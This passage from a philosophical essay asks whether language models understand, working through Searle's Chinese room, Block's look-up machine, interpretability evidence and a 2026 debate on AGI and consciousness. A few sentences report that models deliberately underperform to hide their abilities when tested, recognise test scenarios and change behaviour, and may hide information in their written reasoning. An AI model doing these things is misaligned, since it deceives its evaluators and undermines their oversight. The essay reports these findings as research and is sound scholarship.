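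We also don't know how people compare with models. The students who drew a curved path for the ball may have stored Newton's laws separately from their expectations about moving objects.

### Different, or missing?

Many of these results show that models differ from people, but a failure is evidence against understanding only if it concerns the thing supposedly understood. A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son still understands what a mother is if it can work out the answer whenever the fact is in its prompt. It lacks access to a particular fact. GPT-4o, however, defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then couldn't complete a poem that used it, which does count against its understanding of the scheme.

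The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* interprets the evidence by distinguishing formal competence, which is command of the language itself, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to reason and act in the world. It concludes that models are close to people in formal competence, while the understanding they show when using language to reason and act is real but uneven. This unevenness is easy to miss because we judge other people by how they talk, and in people the two abilities usually go together.

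The differences can also be hard to see in what a model writes. David Bau, who studies the internals of networks, warns in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a model's written reasoning shows only part of what it computes. In that reasoning, a model may even use an ordinary English word to encode information that a human reader wouldn't get from it.

At Starmus, Hinton said that machines will come to understand things people never can, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. A difference between models and people could therefore mean that either the models or the people lack something.

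## Is an internal model of the world enough for understanding?

Suppose that training has given a language model a good internal model of what a text describes, and that the language model uses it to answer questions. The fourth premise of the argument from prediction is that this amounts to understanding the text. Experiments can't establish that premise by themselves, because people can agree about everything inside a network and still disagree about what understanding requires. Two thought experiments from around 1980, which philosophers often mention together, lead to very different views of whether looking inside a network can help settle whether it understands.

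### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants could work out that he didn't. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that they didn't, and that no program could understand them just by being a program.

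Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People pass him more symbols, and he follows the rules to decide which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are a story and some questions, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

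The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders say that he would then have two systems inside him, one for each language. Searle returns to the problem of grounding, objecting that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

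Daniel Dennett defended the systems reply in a later exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. Searle wrote that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had claimed they did, since the reply attributes understanding to the whole system and not to the man. Moving the system into the man's head doesn't obviously change this, because a person's brain can do things the person doesn't understand. For example, people's brains work out distance from small differences between what the two eyes see, and most people have no idea how.

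Suppose the man does Othello-GPT's calculations by hand and has never heard of Othello. Some of the numbers he writes down will encode the board, and if someone changes them in the right way, the next moves he calculates will be legal for the changed board. So his ignorance of the game doesn't show that the system has no representation of it. But Searle could accept this and still deny that the system understands Othello, because on his view the numbers mean nothing to it.

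Searle's argument applies to any program, so if it is sound, none of the findings about the insides of language models can show that they understand. A man could follow the steps of LOOK-UP or EQUATION without knowing what either was for, so Searle would deny that either program understands falling objects at all. He thinks a machine could understand only if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, but he leaves open what those powers are, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would show that a machine has them.

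Searle's Chinese room is also persuasive partly because a man with a rulebook is easy to imagine. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 810 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so at one operation per second the man would take about 26,000 years to produce one token. Searle could fairly reply that slowness doesn't create understanding, but his argument depends on it being obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and that is less obvious when the process is so unlike anything a person could do.

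### Block's stored conversations

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) argues against the view that being intelligent just means behaving in the right way. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The test is a poor version of this view because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and answering with a prepared question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

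Block therefore improved the definition before attacking it. He removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. Then he described a machine that meets this definition. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds one that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line, until the hour is up.

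Nobody could build this machine, because there are too many possible conversations. But if it existed, it would talk as sensibly as a person while only looking things up. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could respond alike in every possible situation even if only one of them was intelligent.

This doesn't mean that a system has to work as people do to be intelligent. Block imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. So the many differences between language models and people don't show that the models lack intelligence, unless the models work in one of the ways that rule it out.

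If Block is right, what researchers find inside a network bears directly on whether it understands. The evidence that Othello-GPT computes its moves from a board suggests that it isn't like Block's machine. However, his example only shows that one kind of processing is not enough for understanding, and doesn't identify a kind that is.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but thinks the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The machine only repeats what its programmers told it to say, like a man who courts a woman with poetry that a friend is whispering to him. This is a fair description of the machine, but we can't tell that someone is reciting unless we know where the lines come from. For a machine, that means finding out how it works or how it came to work that way.

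### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz propose an account of what processing would count as understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they describe three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organization.

The first is conceptual understanding. A model has it when a single feature connects the different forms a thing can take. For example, researchers found a feature for eyes that was active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in ":)" and the carets in "^_^", and for code that draws eyes. To count as a concept, such a feature should respond most strongly only to that thing, and the model should use it to produce its output.

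The second tier, understanding of the state of the world, requires connections between features that match the facts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of sports in general, while features for Michael Jordan raise the probability of basketball and lower that of other sports. These connections are fixed once training ends. Othello-GPT is a more demanding case because it has to update its representation of the board after every move.

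In principled understanding, the third tier, a circuit carries out a general procedure that replaces many memorized facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the small network that learned to add numbers on a clock by placing them on circles. Their later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), describes a similar finding in a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month eight months after June, the model treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

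A network that adds correctly by a general procedure may still not understand addition. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic more reliably than any of these networks, and Searle wrote that his adding machine understands exactly nothing. One of Beckmann and Queloz's reviewers raised a related problem. A climate model contains jet streams, in the sense that a suitable classifier could find them in its simulated winds, but nobody would say that the model understands them.

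Beckmann and Queloz reply that no variable in the climate model represents a jet stream, whereas Othello-GPT represents each tile in a form that a simple linear probe can read, and uses it to choose moves. They also found that the directions representing neighbouring tiles lie close together, roughly reproducing the board's grid, though they didn't test whether the network uses this arrangement. Their reply works better against the reviewer's example than against the calculator, because a calculator also represents its numbers explicitly and uses them.

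A better reply to the calculator objection would appeal to their own starting point, that understanding consists in connections. A calculator's addition isn't connected to anything else, while Llama's works for months, weekdays and hours, which the rest of the network connects to much more. By that standard, though, the small clock network is a poor example of understanding, even though its circuit is the clearest anyone has found, because it can only add.

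### General circuits beside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that language models usually work in these ways. They describe a "motley mix" in which general circuits run alongside memorized answers and shallow rules, with little to coordinate them. Researchers found one circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other parts of the model, which respond to the argument's subject matter, can override it. This may be one reason models, like people, reason better about believable content.

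Memorization and general abilities can still be partly separate. Merullo and colleagues looked for weights that matter for only a few inputs, so that changing them barely affects the average loss. Removing these weights largely stopped a model from reciting its training text and made it worse at answering factual questions from memory. The model mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a text in the prompt.

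Models can have several versions of the general mechanisms too. One team searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a task alone, each time discouraging reuse of connections already found. The team found several circuits with little overlap. Queloz and Beckmann conclude, as the Potemkin study did, that a model's success at one task is a poor guide to its other abilities. The model may get an answer right by using shortcuts, or get one wrong because other mechanisms outweighed a sound circuit.

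They therefore ask for more than the fourth premise does. On their 2026 account, a model understands something if it has circuits that match the structure of the subject, it reliably uses them when they are needed, and they control its answer. A network that uses its world model only occasionally wouldn't qualify. This seems right, since we wouldn't usually say that someone who knows Newton's law of gravitation but often misapplies it understands it.

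Their example is a medical case that Lindsey and colleagues gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain below the ribs on her right side, a headache and high blood pressure. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model chose visual disturbances. Its features for the symptoms had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits its second diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. This is a reason to trust the model in similar cases, but not in medicine generally.

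Queloz and Beckmann also use medicine to answer people who want to describe language models only as pattern-matchers. A doctor who avoids the word "understand" must still decide whether a model's answer depends on how the disease works or only on how medical texts are worded. They argue that in drawing this distinction she is using the concept of understanding under another name. The distinction matters, but in other cases people draw it without speaking of understanding. An engineer may trust a bridge simulation because its equations are right without believing that it understands bridges.

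In their earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz also conceded that what a model learns in training may not help it discover a new principle on the spot. Their evidence was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. That evidence is out of date, since the ARC Prize Foundation reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. Models can now solve such puzzles, but the score doesn't establish whether they use anything like a general principle to do so.

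### Falling dominoes and one-sentence proofs

A system might also track everything that happens but miss the reason for it. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that pop back up after they fall. To test whether a number is prime, someone sets up that many dominoes in the section used for input and pushes the first. One chain falls if the number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and a different chain falls if it is prime.

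Suppose the number is 641 and a certain domino in the first chain never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this by the fact that none of its neighbours fell either, and explain that in the same way. But the explanation a person would want is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about any particular domino.

Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematical proofs. The mathematician Don Zagier found a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For example, 13 is 2² + 3². Many mathematicians can check each step of the proof but don't feel that they understand it, because they can't see why anyone would think of those steps. Their third example is Niels Bohr's theory that electrons in an atom jump between fixed orbits. A person could picture the jumps perfectly without knowing that Bohr introduced them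 to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

They conclude only that human understanding doesn't consist in having a world model, not that AI systems can't understand. By a world model they mean a representation of objects, their states and the rules for how these change. A critic could reply that "641 is prime" can count as one of the states. They answer that a framework that can add any abstract idea as a state explains less and becomes hard to disprove.

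That is a good objection to treating Othello-GPT's board, or a map of cities, as representative of understanding in general. It is weaker against Sutskever's claim, which concerns whatever produced the text. A mathematician writing a proof has a strategy, and a system that predicts the proof well may need to represent that strategy as well as the rules of logic. But most of the experiments have looked for simpler states, such as board positions and dates, so they provide little evidence about whether models represent reasons.

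### An argument about intelligence in *Nature*

The same disagreement about what counts came up in 2026 in a dispute over whether language models are already as intelligent as people. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered that the evidence clearly shows they are. In a critical article, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) quotes their definition of general intelligence as "having sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in each. Chen, Belkin and colleagues take what people can do, not perfection, as the standard, and they count success in the Turing test as evidence.

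Block's machine would be a problem for this ability-based account, because it would seem to have both breadth and depth within its hour of conversation. A defender can reply that no real system could store that many conversations, so in practice wide-ranging success is good evidence against a look-up table. But it is much weaker evidence against the mixture of general circuits and shortcuts that researchers find.

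Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in Marcus's newsletter. They argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In one comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often became less confident or declined to judge, while the models gave confident ratings even if the uncertainty was stated in the input.

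Their argument combines two accounts of understanding. When they object that similar outputs can hide different processes, they assume a model-based account. When they complain that models are unreliable in new situations, they are asking for better abilities, a test that Chen, Belkin and colleagues could accept as fair. New results can more easily weaken the second complaint. They described the proofs that models had found as isolated successes that mostly recombined existing techniques. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that software can check, though it warned that the others could contain errors.

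They also go too far in claiming that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into the process behind it. In their own example, pigeons learned to tell photographs that included people from photographs that didn't. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, which at least shows that they hadn't just memorized the training set.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection. He argues that people and language models aren't symmetrical cases, although Chen, Belkin and colleagues treat both as black boxes and compare their outputs. Nobody fully knows how human minds work, and our concept of intelligence comes from them. Language models were designed by people, and in his view their known mechanism, statistical optimization of token prediction, is enough to explain what they do. He thinks that showing a model is intelligent would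 require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

Vannacci adopts neither of the main accounts and would infer understanding only when no other explanation will do. Oddly, this means that if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, there would be no reason left to say that people understand anything. On a model-based account, one would look for understanding in that full explanation of the mechanism. His argument also involves the re-description fallacy, because one can't tell from a training objective what the trained network computes.

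But he is right that the two cases differ, and Salvaggio gives a better reason. Developers build language models to produce text that resembles human writing, so Salvaggio considers it circular to test for intelligence by looking for that resemblance. We learn more when an uncoached person passes an exam than when someone trained on thousands of similar papers does. Behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in models than in people, which gives researchers another reason to look inside the models.

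### Do models have to be conscious?

In a 2026 interview reported in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, Hinton also said of current AI models, "I believe they're already conscious." He cites their behavior during tests, where some perform worse to hide their abilities or ask whether they are being tested. Researchers then write that the model was aware of being tested, and Hinton says that in everyday speech "aware" means conscious. He also thinks people resist the idea because they want to believe they are special.

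Critics reply that a model can recognize a test without experiencing anything. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has compared believing that a language model is conscious to believing that a convincing deepfake is real. In his view, people have to consider where the evidence came from as well as how convincing its details are.

The word "aware" can mean two things, so it doesn't settle the question either. Block later distinguished between information that a system can use to reason and act, and experience, which is what it feels like to be in a certain state. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was aware of a test in the first sense when it represented some invented emails as fake and behaved accordingly. Hinton's examples are good evidence for this kind of awareness, but not for experience. There is also no agreed test for experience. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists several experiments that read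 or edit a network's world model, but its evidence on consciousness is little more than models' reports about themselves, which researchers generally consider weak.

The argument from prediction doesn't depend on Hinton being right about this. Its first three premises concern what a network represents and how it uses those representations, and the fourth doesn't mention experience on a model-based or ability-based account of understanding. Consciousness also wouldn't be enough for understanding, since a dog watching a game of chess is presumably conscious but doesn't understand the game.

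Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. In their review of machine understanding, Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The person seems to understand the difference better, or in a new way. Perhaps a system that can't consciously imagine anything would lack this understanding.

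If so, predicting text would not be enough for that kind of understanding unless it also produced experience, and the argument does not show that it does. Two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, whether or not either feels anything.
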